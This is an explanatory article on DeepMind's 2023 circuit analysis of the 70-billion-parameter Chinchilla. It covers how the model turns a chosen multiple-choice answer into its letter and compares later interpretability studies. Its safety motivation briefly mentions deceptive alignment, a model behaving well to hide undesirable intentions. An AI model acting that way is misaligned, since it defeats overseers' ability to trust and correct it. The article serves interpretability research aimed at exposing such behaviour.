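# DeepMind's July 2023 circuit analysis of the Chinchilla language model

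## The question, the model and the choice of task

In circuit analysis, a researcher picks one behaviour of a trained neural network, looks for the small set of internal components that produces it, and tries to work out what each component does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a model's outputs by the computations inside it. Until 2023 researchers had mostly used circuit analysis on small language models, and it was unclear whether the methods would work on a large one. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They studied a narrow question, which was how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter when it answers a multiple-choice question correctly.

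All seven authors worked at Google DeepMind, the company that built Chinchilla. They released the paper as a preprint on 18 July 2023. Two days later Neel Nanda, one of the seven, posted it with an informal summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. Tom Lieberum led the project, which Vladimir Mikulik had proposed, and did most of the experiments. Matthew Rahtz helped with the analysis, and János Kramár redesigned the code so that it could handle large models. Nanda, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving gave high-level advice. In the Forum post, Nanda says that he was not a main contributor or main advisor, and that the views on scaling there are his own.

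The research is motivated by safety. Understanding a model's internal reasoning in detail could help people oversee it, and might expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide undesirable intentions. These uses have little value if the methods work only on toy models.

Lieberum and colleagues set out to address two weaknesses of earlier work. The obvious one was that the models studied were small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied models with at most two layers and without the MLP layers of a standard transformer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known circuit in a real language model, but it used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, about 600 times fewer than Chinchilla.

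The DeepMind team also thought that earlier circuit studies explained too little about what information passes between components. Wang and colleagues, for example, studied sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving a drink to someone. GPT-2 completes such a sentence with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found 26 components mainly responsible for this behavior and traced which ones feed into which. The DeepMind team wanted to understand the information being passed well enough to predict how the circuit would behave on prompts unlike those used to find it. Their criticism is about emphasis, since Wang and colleagues did check, for instance, that some of the components copy whatever name they attend to.

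### The parts of a transformer

Chinchilla is a transformer, the design used in most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, gives the dimensions used below.

At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which in Chinchilla has 8,192 numbers. It starts as a representation of the token at that position. The model's components then read from it and add their outputs to it, layer after layer. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every component communicates with later ones through it.

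One kind of component is the attention head, which moves information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three short vectors, each 128 numbers long in Chinchilla. The query encodes what the head is looking for from that position, the key encodes what the position offers to such a search, and the value holds what the head will copy if the two match. In the standard form, the weight that a head gives to position *j* when it writes to position *i* is

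$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *d* their length. The softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, passes the result through one more matrix, and adds it to the stream at position *i*. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the head in effect copies from that one place.

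The other kind is the MLP, or feed-forward block, and each layer has one. It processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. It expands the stream's vector to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result again. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that attention usually routes information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

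An attention head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) includes this rule in its definition of attention. In a multiple-choice question, the label "B" comes before the words of option B, so the residual stream at the label cannot contain any information about those words. The model therefore has to link an answer's text to its label at some later position.

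After the last layer the model multiplies the final stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. Since the stream is a sum of outputs, the logits are a sum too. Lieberum and colleagues write this out for Chinchilla, leaving aside the vector with which the stream began:

$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U}{r}\,\Bigl(\sum_{\ell=1}^{80} m_\ell \;+\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{80}\sum_{n=1}^{64} h_{\ell,n}\Bigr)$$

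Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $h_{\ell,n}$ is the output of head $n$ in that layer. The model divides the final residual stream by its root mean square, $r$. If $r is held fixed, each component's direct contribution to the logit of a token such as "C" can be calculated separately from a single run.

The formula also gives how many nodes there are to search. Chinchilla's 80 layers of 64 heads make 5,120 heads, and its 80 MLPs bring the total to 5,200 nodes, of which the team singled out 45. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis. The DeepMind team usually treated the same head at two token positions as two nodes, so a 100-token prompt has 520,000 candidates.

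This is still a coarse way to divide the model. By the published dimensions, each MLP has 32,768 hidden neurons, and the study treats them all as one unit. Lieberum and colleagues concede that single neurons, or groups of them, would probably be a better unit, and say they used whole MLPs only because they did not investigate the MLPs more deeply.

### Why multiple choice

The questions came from MMLU, a standard test of language models introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions, which cover 57 subjects, from practice exams and other free sources. Each question has four options. Chinchilla had scored 67.6% on the test in 2022, compared with 25% for guessing and 89.8% for human experts.

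MMLU is usually treated as a test of knowledge, but it also tests whether a model, having settled on an answer, can produce the letter beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this ability symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, and showed that a capable model can be very bad at it. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it chose "A". When they reversed the order, it still chose "A", which now meant French beans.

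This second step attracted the DeepMind team. It is algorithmic, like the tasks on which circuit analysis had succeeded before, and in the Chinchilla family only the largest model could do it. They laid out each question in this form:

```
(a sentence that names the topic) (the question)
(A) first answer text
(B) second answer text
(C) third answer text
(D) fourth answer text
Answer: (
```

The opening sentence describes "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" that answers multiple-choice questions about the topic. In the paper's example, the topic is sociology and the question is when Marx expected religion to disappear.

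The prompt ends with an open parenthesis because of how models divide text into tokens. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, that most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. If the prompt had stopped at the colon, Chinchilla could have spread its prediction over several versions of "C", and an analysis that followed one logit per letter would have missed part of the answer. The open parenthesis makes the bare letter the natural next token. The tokeniser also separates each letter from its parentheses in the list of options, so a head that copies the label is copying the answer token.

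Lieberum and colleagues scored three Chinchilla models on MMLU in two ways to show that the smaller models lacked the second step in particular. Scoring by label checks whether the model favours the right letter, and scoring by text checks whether it favours the words of the right answer. Each prompt gave five solved questions before the one to answer (5-shot).

| Parameters | Accuracy by label | Accuracy by text |
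|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model performs at about chance when it is scored on the letter of the answer. It gets 32% when it is scored on the text of the answer, which suggests that it has some of the knowledge but cannot match it to the right letter. This is weak evidence, because 32% is only seven points above chance. However, the text score may well understate what the model knows because, as Robinson and colleagues argue, it reflects both how likely a phrase is as an answer and how likely it is as English.

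Other work had encountered the same effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) shows the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scoring at about chance in all four of MMLU's subject groups, which readers could easily take for a lack of knowledge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that listing the options in the prompt tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Scores then seem to jump at a certain model size, an appearance the paper calls "arguably misleading".

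A synthetic test gives cleaner evidence because it requires no knowledge beyond the ability to read the question. Each question names a token and asks which option matches it. In the published example, the token is "concent" and the options are "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance.

The smaller models had learned to answer with A, B, C or D, but not how to tell which letter was correct. This follows from their loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct letter, out of its whole vocabulary. The smaller models had a loss of about 1.39, or ln 4, which is what a model would have if it put a quarter of its probability on each letter. Their loss would have been higher if they had spread probability over other tokens or confidently favoured one letter regardless of the question.

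### What the choice left out

Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla gets from an answer to its letter. They deliberately left the retrieval of knowledge to later work, so the study does not explain how the model knows anything about Marx. This limit seems sensible for a first attempt at this scale, but it excludes the part of the problem that is hardest to write down as an algorithm.

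The researchers also kept only six of MMLU's 57 subjects, choosing ones on which Chinchilla does particularly well and assuming that a circuit is easier to find where the model performs reliably. The paper does not name the six. Sociology, the subject of the example prompt, is one of four on which Chinchilla had scored above 90% in 2022. The results therefore mostly describe the model when it answers correctly, and may not apply to questions it answers wrongly or with low confidence. The study also does not examine what the same components do in ordinary text, where they may function quite differently.

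The accuracy table and the circuit analysis also use different prompts. The table's prompts include five solved examples, while all the circuit work used 0-shot prompts, which have none. A 0-shot prompt has one set of labels instead of six, which makes it much easier to see which label a head attends to. However, the 68% is therefore not the model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to study the circuit.

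The authors address the question in the paper's title more directly in a footnote. They think the skill appears only at 70 billion parameters because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and probably not because the task is inherently hard for neural networks to learn. They did not test this, but evidence from elsewhere is consistent with it. Robinson and colleagues found that Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on computer code, was far better than GPT-3 at choosing the same answer when the options were reordered. Size also seemed to matter, since a smaller model with a different kind of extra training stayed near chance. Later models with far fewer than 70 billion parameters can do the task. Gu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored 78.6% on a set of school science questions when answering by label.

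If the footnote is right, the team tested their tools in a large network on a computation that a much smaller one could have learned. Success would be good evidence that the tools can handle 5,200 nodes, but fairly weak evidence that they work on behaviours that need a model of that size.

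## Finding the components that produce the answer letter

Lieberum and colleagues started at the model's output and worked backwards, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2. They looked for nodes that directly raise the correct letter's logit, tested those nodes by intervening on them, and then investigated which earlier nodes feed into them.

### Scoring every node from one run

A node's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit without passing through later nodes. Only nodes at the last token position can have a direct effect, because information from earlier positions can reach the last position only through a later attention head. That leaves 5,200 candidate nodes, regardless of the prompt's length.

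Logit attribution uses the fact that the logits are a sum to calculate all these direct effects from a single run. If $f$ is a node's output at the last position, and $W_U$ and $r$ are the unembedding and the root mean square as before, the node contributes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{r}\,W_U f$$

The result is a list of what the node adds to the logit of each token in the vocabulary.

These raw numbers do not show whether a node helps the model choose between the letters, since that choice depends only on the differences between the four logits. The team therefore subtracted the node's average contribution to the four letters. If $t$ is the correct letter, the net direct effect is

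$$\Delta^{\text{net}}_t = \Delta_t - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_A + \Delta_B + \Delta_C + \Delta_D\right)$$

In an invented example where A is correct, a head adds 2.0 to A's logit, 0.4 to B's, and 0.2 each to C's and D's. The mean is 0.7, so the head's net effect on A is 1.3.

The subtraction hides some relevant nodes. If the head had added 2.0 to all four letters, it would have scored zero, even though it would have made the model more likely to answer with a letter. Lieberum and colleagues found several such nodes in their exploratory work. They could have kept these nodes by subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary, but they wanted to know how the model picks one letter over the others.

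The formula also treats $r$ as fixed, but each node's output is part of the stream that $r$ measures, so removing a node changes $r$ and rescales every logit. The team found that patching one node changes $r$ only slightly, and warned that the approximation may fail if someone zeroes out components in the last few layers. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the same shortcut on the attention heads of GPT-2 small and found that its average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. The error is probably smaller in Chinchilla, which has far more nodes, but the GPT-2 result is a reason not to give much weight to small differences between nodes.

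The team averaged each node's net direct effect on the correct letter over 128 randomly chosen prompts. A few nodes had moderately large effects, and a long tail of others had small ones. The top 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLPs), under 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect, though the 80% threshold is arbitrary. The sum excludes nodes whose direct effect is consistently negative. Wang and colleagues had found heads in GPT-2 that reliably lower the right answer's logit, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

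### Patching the nodes

Logit attribution is calculated from an unmodified run, so the team used activation patching to see what happens when a node changes. They ran the model on a question with the answer, say, A and saved one node's output. Then they ran it on a question with the answer C, replacing that node's output with the saved one. If the logit of A rises relative to the other letters, the node carries information about the answer. Later nodes respond to the change as they normally would, so patching measures the node's total effect.

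Across the 45 nodes, total effects were only loosely correlated with direct effects. Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, which suggests that it works mainly through later nodes. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had total effects much smaller than their direct effects. The team later studied the head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62, most closely.

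Lieberum and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation. They suggest that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, but did not investigate this. They also mention possible side effects of mixing activations from two prompts, and the fixed $r$ in the direct effects.

There is some evidence that later nodes can compensate for an intervention. Three members of the team also worked on *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which was published the same month and studied the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which tend to lower the logit of the model's favoured token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

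That study altered whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families also compensated when a single head was removed. The compensation was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from the final normalisation, which logit attribution holds fixed.

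A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that L40 H62 is unimportant in the undisturbed model. But a head's direct effect overstates its importance if later MLPs routinely cancel part of what it writes.

On prompts where B was correct, almost all of the 45 nodes had a negative total effect, although the team had selected them for raising the correct letter's logit. The team does not know why, but suspects that other nodes compensate, which distorts the measurements. Total effects also varied widely between prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts.

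The team chose the 45 nodes by direct effect alone. The list could therefore include false positives, which are nodes whose contribution later nodes always cancel. The obvious remedy was to drop nodes with a low total effect, but the team decided against this because the total effects were so hard to interpret.

They then patched all 45 nodes at once and compared three results:

- **Base:** the model runs normally on the second question, scored against that question's answer.
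- **Random targets:** the model runs normally on the second question, scored against the first question's answer.
- **Patched:** the model runs on the first question with the 45 outputs from the second, scored against the second question's answer.

(The paper's main text mistakenly gives the first two the same definition, but a later caption defines them correctly.) The patched runs recovered most of the loss and accuracy of the base runs. This is the best causal evidence for the list, but it is limited. The logits are a sum, and these nodes supply most of its positive part, so overwriting all of them nearly overwrites the answer. Beyond that, the experiment shows that the rest of the model does not undo the change.

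The team's patching method also cannot show that the list of components is complete. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising, which the DeepMind team used, inserts activations from the prompt with the desired answer into a run on another prompt, and shows which activations are sufficient to produce that answer. Noising inserts activations from another prompt into a run on the original prompt, and shows which activations are necessary to keep the answer.

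Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's saved output already includes the effect of the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone isn't enough, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words.

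For the same reason, patching the final nodes in Chinchilla can restore the answer even when none of the nodes that computed it are patched. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only a cross-section of the circuit. Noising, in turn, misses nodes that have a backup. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining the two methods.

### What the final nodes do

Most of the 13 MLPs are specialised. They contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, and contribute little or even do harm when the answer is another letter. An MLP cannot read other positions, so these MLPs must be responding to information that attention heads have brought to the last token.

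Because the team treated each MLP as one unit, it is unclear whether an effect on two letters comes from two separate groups of neurons or from one group with a mixed role. The pattern may also be specific to Chinchilla. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that the MLPs in Olmo 7B, a smaller open model, raised the logits of all the answer letters about equally. A few attention heads accounted for the preference for the correct letter.

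For the 32 heads, the team looked at where each one attends from the last token. An attention weight alone can mislead, because a head may attend strongly to a token whose value vector is close to zero and so copy almost nothing. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. This gave four rough classes:

| Class | Where the head attends from the last token |
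|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the correct option |
| Uniform | All four labels, about equally |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed label |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The boundaries between the groups of heads are not sharp, and the appendix has a further group of miscellaneous heads. The amplification heads sit late in the model and attend to the most recent tokens, so the researchers guess that they gather and strengthen information already there.

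The correct letter heads are the only class that plainly looks like a general method for choosing an answer. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes similar heads in other models, called "select-and-copy" heads, which select an option's label based on the meaning of the options and copy it to the output.

The single letter heads are harder to explain. Most of them seem to behave the same way whichever option is correct, and a head that reads only the label B gets no information from it about whether B is right. Lieberum and colleagues note that several such heads could still work together as a general method.

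Under the scoring formula, if a head's output never changed with the answer, its net effects on A, B, C and D would add up to zero, and so would its average over questions with evenly spread answers. A single letter head on the list must therefore respond to the answer in some way, unless the sample of prompts was uneven. In the comments on Lieberum and colleagues' Forum post, a member of the project recalls a hunch that some of these heads are "proto-correct-letter-heads", but the team never investigated it.

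The attention patterns also help to rule out an algorithm similar to the one induction heads use. Induction heads, which are common in language models, continue repeated sequences. If "Mary Smith" appears early in a text and "Mary" appears again, an earlier head copies information about the first "Mary" to the position of "Smith". The induction head finds that position and predicts "Smith". To answer a multiple-choice question in a similar way, a model would copy each label forward onto the answer text that follows it. The last token would then attend to the text of the correct answer and read the label there.

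In Chinchilla, the heads that produce the answer letter attend to the labels, not the answer text. Since each label comes before its answer text, the model has most likely selected an answer before these heads act, and they attend to the label only to retrieve its letter.

The authors point out a loophole. The label C comes after the texts of options A and B, so its position can hold information about whether either was right. A head could ignore every label that comes after the right answer and, among the rest, attend most to the one with the most wrong answers before it. If C is right, this excludes D and ranks C above B and A. The head would find the answer and its letter in one step. The authors think L30 H45 may do something like this.

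More recent work shows that the necessary information can be present at a label. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that the residual stream at a label differed according to whether the option before it was correct, in both a 3-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

If the correct letter heads only fetch a letter, something must tell them which label to attend to. That information has to arrive through their queries at the last token. The team looked for its source with path patching, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced. It changes what one node passes to another while leaving everything else the second node receives as it was. The input to a node, before normalisation, is a sum of earlier outputs, so the researcher can subtract the sender's output on the first prompt and add its output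 on the second:

$$x' = x - f(\text{first prompt}) + f(\text{second prompt})$$

Here $x$ is the input to the correct letter head and $f$ is the output of the node under test. The team measured how much each substitution shifted the head's attention towards the second prompt's correct label.

Six heads had the strongest effects. L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20 attend to the last tokens of the correct answer's text, and the authors call them content gatherers. These heads sometimes divide their attention between several answers, which may reflect uncertainty in the model. The other three, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. They may clean up or amplify what the content gatherers have written there, but this is speculation.

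L24 H18 had the most consistent effect, which explains its odd result in the earlier patching experiment. It barely changes the letter's logit directly, but it influences the heads that do. The paper is not entirely consistent about which heads are content gatherers, since an appendix also gives that label to L28 H23, which is not among the six.

This kind of mechanism may be common. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend from the last token to the text of an option and pass on which option it is. The paper likens them more to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads.

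Wong and colleagues also found evidence that a model picks an answer first and looks up its letter later. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the residual stream. Just after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. When they reassigned the letters without moving the answer texts, the probe's predictions followed the answer's position, not its letter. Probes could predict the letter only near the end of the prompt.

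In their experiments, however, editing the early signal after the last option hardly changed the answer, while a similar edit at the final parenthesis did change it. An analysis that starts from the last token, as the Chinchilla study does, can miss where the model first determines an answer, but being able to read a signal at an earlier point doesn't prove that the model uses it.

The other half of the mechanism is what a correct letter head copies. For each head, the team calculated how much it would raise a label's logit if it gave all its attention to that label. They repeated the calculation with the residual stream from different depths of the model. The effect grew steadily with depth, so the information that "this token is a B" builds up gradually at the label's position.

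A large, diffuse set of MLPs, mainly after layer 15, strengthens the identity of each label's letter, and other attention heads contribute little. The MLPs do this whether or not the label is the correct one. The authors call them "symbol binding MLPs", a slightly confusing name because they do not connect the letter to an answer's text. Their contributions differ between correct letter heads, so the heads do not all read the letter from exactly the same directions in the residual stream.

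This gives a plausible route from answer to letter. Content gatherers bring information about the chosen answer to the last token. Correct letter heads use that information to find the label, then copy the letter that the MLPs have strengthened there. Lieberum and colleagues stress that they did not validate every connection in their circuit diagram. They believe that the amplification heads pass on some of what the correct letter heads write, but they infer this from where the amplification heads are and where they attend. They also did not establish whether the MLPs that strengthen the letter supply the keys that a correct letter head uses to find the label.

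The earlier steps are less well understood. The content gatherers read the last token of an answer's text, but the study does not show how the meaning of the whole answer reaches that token, or how a content gatherer finds the right answer. The authors guess that the content gatherer's query is a compressed version of the question, and that it matches whichever answer resembles it most.

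## Working out what the correct letter heads compute

On ordinary MMLU questions, a correct letter head attends to the right label and copies its letter. Its queries and keys could identify that label in several ways, for example as "the second label in the list", "the letter B" or "the token at position 110". These descriptions may all match the same token in one prompt, but different tokens if the labels or the length of the question change. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know which description the heads use, since this determines how they would behave on other prompts. They hoped to describe the heads' computation in a few lines of pseudocode.

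### Reducing a head to three directions

Lieberum and colleagues ran Chinchilla on 1,024 prompts from their six MMLU subjects. For each correct letter head they saved the query at the last token, and the keys and values at the four labels. They then split every query and key into its average over the dataset (written with a bar) and a remainder specific to the prompt and, for keys, the label (written with a tilde). The product that sets the attention becomes a sum of four terms:

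$$(\bar{q} + \tilde{q}) \cdot (\bar{k} + \tilde{k}) = \bar{q} \cdot \bar{k} + \tilde{q} \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot \tilde{k} + \tilde{q} \cdot \tilde{k}$$

The two terms with $\bar{k}$ are the same for all four labels of a prompt, so they cannot favour one label over another, but they may still separate labels from the rest of the text. The heads attend almost only to labels, and the authors guess that $\bar{q}$ encodes a search for labels of any kind.

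The term $\bar{q} \cdot \tilde{k}$ could carry information about the answer only if the keys alone did, for example if a label held information about whether an earlier option was right. The team averaged each term over 256 prompts for each correct letter and found that only $\tilde{q} \cdot \tilde{k}$ carried useful information about the answer. A correct letter head therefore needs both a query that specifies a label and keys that differ between labels.

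This closes the loophole for the correct letter heads. It does not cover L30 H45, which the researchers suspect uses the loophole, because they class that head as miscellaneous.

The team then pooled each head's centred queries and keys and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variance, and further directions added much less. For the values, which the team did not centre, three directions captured 80–90%.

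The number three is not very surprising, because any head that cleanly distinguishes four labels would give it. If the keys form four clusters, one per label, and average to zero overall, the cluster centres span at most three dimensions. It is more interesting that the queries and keys share the same three dimensions, since the queries could have used three different ones, for a total of six. Some overlap was necessary, because perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero, but it could have been slight.

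The team also tested whether the heads still work without the other 125 dimensions. First, they recalculated each head's direct effect using low-rank queries, keys and values, and found no substantial difference. Then they patched attention by taking the label keys and the final query from a second prompt, reducing them to three dimensions, computing the resulting attention, and inserting it at the last token of the first prompt. This changed the answer as much as the full 128-dimensional version did. Both versions recovered less of the model's performance than patching all 45 nodes, since they changed only the correct letter heads.

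The team plotted the three dimensions for L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect. Its keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Queries for questions whose answer is B point towards the B keys, and likewise for the other letters, but the query clusters are more blurred than the key clusters. The team speculates that a label's key stays the same whichever option is right, and that the spread in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. In every correct letter head, however, the cluster centres of at least two letters overlap significantly.

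### Testing "Nth item in a list"

The team's guess was that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list. If so, the compressed version of a head should keep working when the list looks different. They kept the directions they had found with A, B, C and D, altered the prompts, and repeated the attention patching:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons in place of line breaks | Little change |
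| No opening sentence about a knowledgeable AI | Little change |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Low-rank attention recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | Chinchilla does the task badly even without patching |

The random letters are the most informative case. With a list labelled O, E, B, P, the three dimensions are still useful, but less so than with A to D. They should be useless here if they encoded only the identity of the letters A to D, and just as useful as before if they encoded only the place in the list.

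The number test provides little evidence about the hypothesis, because Chinchilla hardly ever succeeded at it. Chinchilla's tokeniser merges a number with its parentheses, so the team had to change the prompt, writing the labels as "1:" and altering the ending. They also had to count several ways of writing each answer. The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing on this test. The team observed informally that the values at the numbers looked intact but that the heads barely attended to them, which suggests a failure in matching queries with keys.

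The geometry helps to explain the partial success with letters. The team compared the queries and keys from altered prompts with the original key clusters. In L40 H62, their directions stayed mostly similar. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was usually very high for keys and mostly above 0.6 for queries. But the queries and keys were shorter along those directions for random letters, even when these were in alphabetical order, and shorter still for numbers.

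Shorter vectors matter because the softmax magnifies differences between scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that the right label's score is 4 higher than each of the other three. It gets about 95% of the attention among the labels. If the prompt-specific parts of the query and the keys all shrink by half, the difference falls to 1 and the right label gets about 48%. The head still attends most to the right label, but it copies a mixture of letters.

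Lieberum and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiments do not distinguish between. The dimensions may encode both a general feature for an item's position in a list and a more specific feature for the letters A to D. Or they may encode only the list feature, which works best on A, B, C, D because such lists were far more common in the training data.

The researchers also considered a purely positional code, in which the query would encode a token position such as 110 and each key would encode its own position. They argue that such a code should have made patching fail, because the labels stood at different positions in the two prompts used, and that it would have made the key clusters looser. The second argument seems stronger. The patch took the query and the label keys from the same prompt, so their positions could still have matched. But the position of B varies with the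 length of the question, so keys that encoded it would have varied too.

The values are easier to interpret. Low-rank values built from the labels A to D worked poorly with other labels, as expected if the values carry the letter to be copied. The team therefore compressed only the queries and keys in the altered-prompt tests.

### The pseudocode and its limits

In the pseudocode, a correct letter head reads an item number from each position (the keys) and the number of the correct item from the last token (the query). It finds the position where the key best matches the query, takes the identity of the token there (the value), and raises that token's logit.

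This pseudocode is the ordinary attention mechanism with its parts named, so only the names are informative. The name "item number" suggests that the head treats ABCD, VXYZ and 1234 alike, but the tests show that it does not. The authors use the labels 1, 2, C, D as an example of where the code might mislead. The keys for "1" and "2" may well be much shorter than those for "C" and "D", and attention depends on how all four compare, yet the code read literally implies that the head would handle this list like any other. The pseudocode omits the key lengths, and the authors found no simple way to include them.

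The team concludes that code-like descriptions may suit a coarse account of a whole circuit, but that predicting a single head's behaviour in detail probably requires the linear algebra itself. This is a sizeable concession, since they had aimed to understand the heads well enough to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The account does carry over to different questions with the same labels. On the synthetic task that asks which option matches a given token, the team found largely the same nodes, including the same correct letter heads.

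*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) summarises the study as showing that the correct letter heads encode the options' "ordering ID", meaning their place in the list. It omits the qualification, which Wiegreffe and colleagues include, that this does not hold entirely for labels other than A to D.

### Position and letter in other models

Researchers later studied similar questions in open models, most of them far smaller than Chinchilla. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on three tasks. Averaged over several sets of labels, all three models scored more than 20 points above chance on each task. One task requires only copying from the prompt, which states, for example, that corn is yellow, then asks what colour corn is and lists four colours. Olmo's accuracy on this task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training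 steps.

The most direct test of "find the place, then fetch the letter" is in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). Suppose one prompt has the labels Q, Z, R, X and its first option is right, while another has M, F, T, K and its third option is right. A researcher copies part of the residual stream from the second prompt into the first. The model should then output "R", the first prompt's third label, if that part encodes the answer's place, or "T" if it encodes the letter.

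Mueller and colleagues searched for 16 directions in the residual stream that would transfer the place alone. On a colour-copying task, the models gave the predicted answer in the following share of cases:

| Model | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78% | 100% |

These figures average over pairs of prompts that differ in the answer's place, in the letters, or in both. The search method trains the directions to fit the hypothesis, and Lieberum and colleagues point out that this carries a higher risk of overfitting than their own decomposition. The colour task had only about a hundred examples, which increases that risk. But the best layers also reached 88% in Gemma and 84% in Llama on a much larger set of school science questions. These results are stronger evidence for a separate representation of place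 than the Chinchilla study provides, though they concern the residual stream and do not identify the heads that use that representation.

Unusual labels also cause trouble in some of these models. Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see which token the model favoured at that stage. Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though the labels in the prompt were Q, Z, R and X. Olmo switched abruptly to the right labels at layer 29 of 32, and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. When the labels were 1 to 4, neither model gave noticeable probability to those letters first.

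Patching gave a similar result in Olmo. With ordinary labels, the decisive layer was 24, where a single attention head produced the effect; with random letters, it was layer 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the label at that position. That would fit the pseudocode, which handles the two separately. However, the early preference for A to D suggests that the position and its usual letter are partly entangled, much as in Chinchilla.

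How far a label's place in the list is entangled with its alphabetical order varies by model. Wong and colleagues, who found that the winning option is readable before its letter, also looked at how the residual stream is arranged at the labels. When they shuffled the labels, the arrangement changed substantially in Qwen3-8B, as if the two were entangled. In Llama-3.2-3B, it still mostly followed the order of the options.

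### Heads that read the option instead of the label

Several newer models seem to rely on heads that work differently from Chinchilla's correct letter heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* examines questions that a model answers correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. In Llama-3 8B, restoring the original output of one head, L17 H24, raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47 percentage points. Restoring only the head's attention pattern raised it by 42 points. This "decision head" attends mainly to the line break after an option, and the paper reports similar heads in Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

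The outputs of L17 H24 also form a tetrahedron. Three components hold 84.5% of their variance, and the fourth adds only 1.9%. As with Chinchilla, four clusters would give roughly this result anyway, so the patching results are stronger evidence. Patching those three directions alone raised the right answer's probability by 50 percentage points, while patching everything else changed almost nothing.

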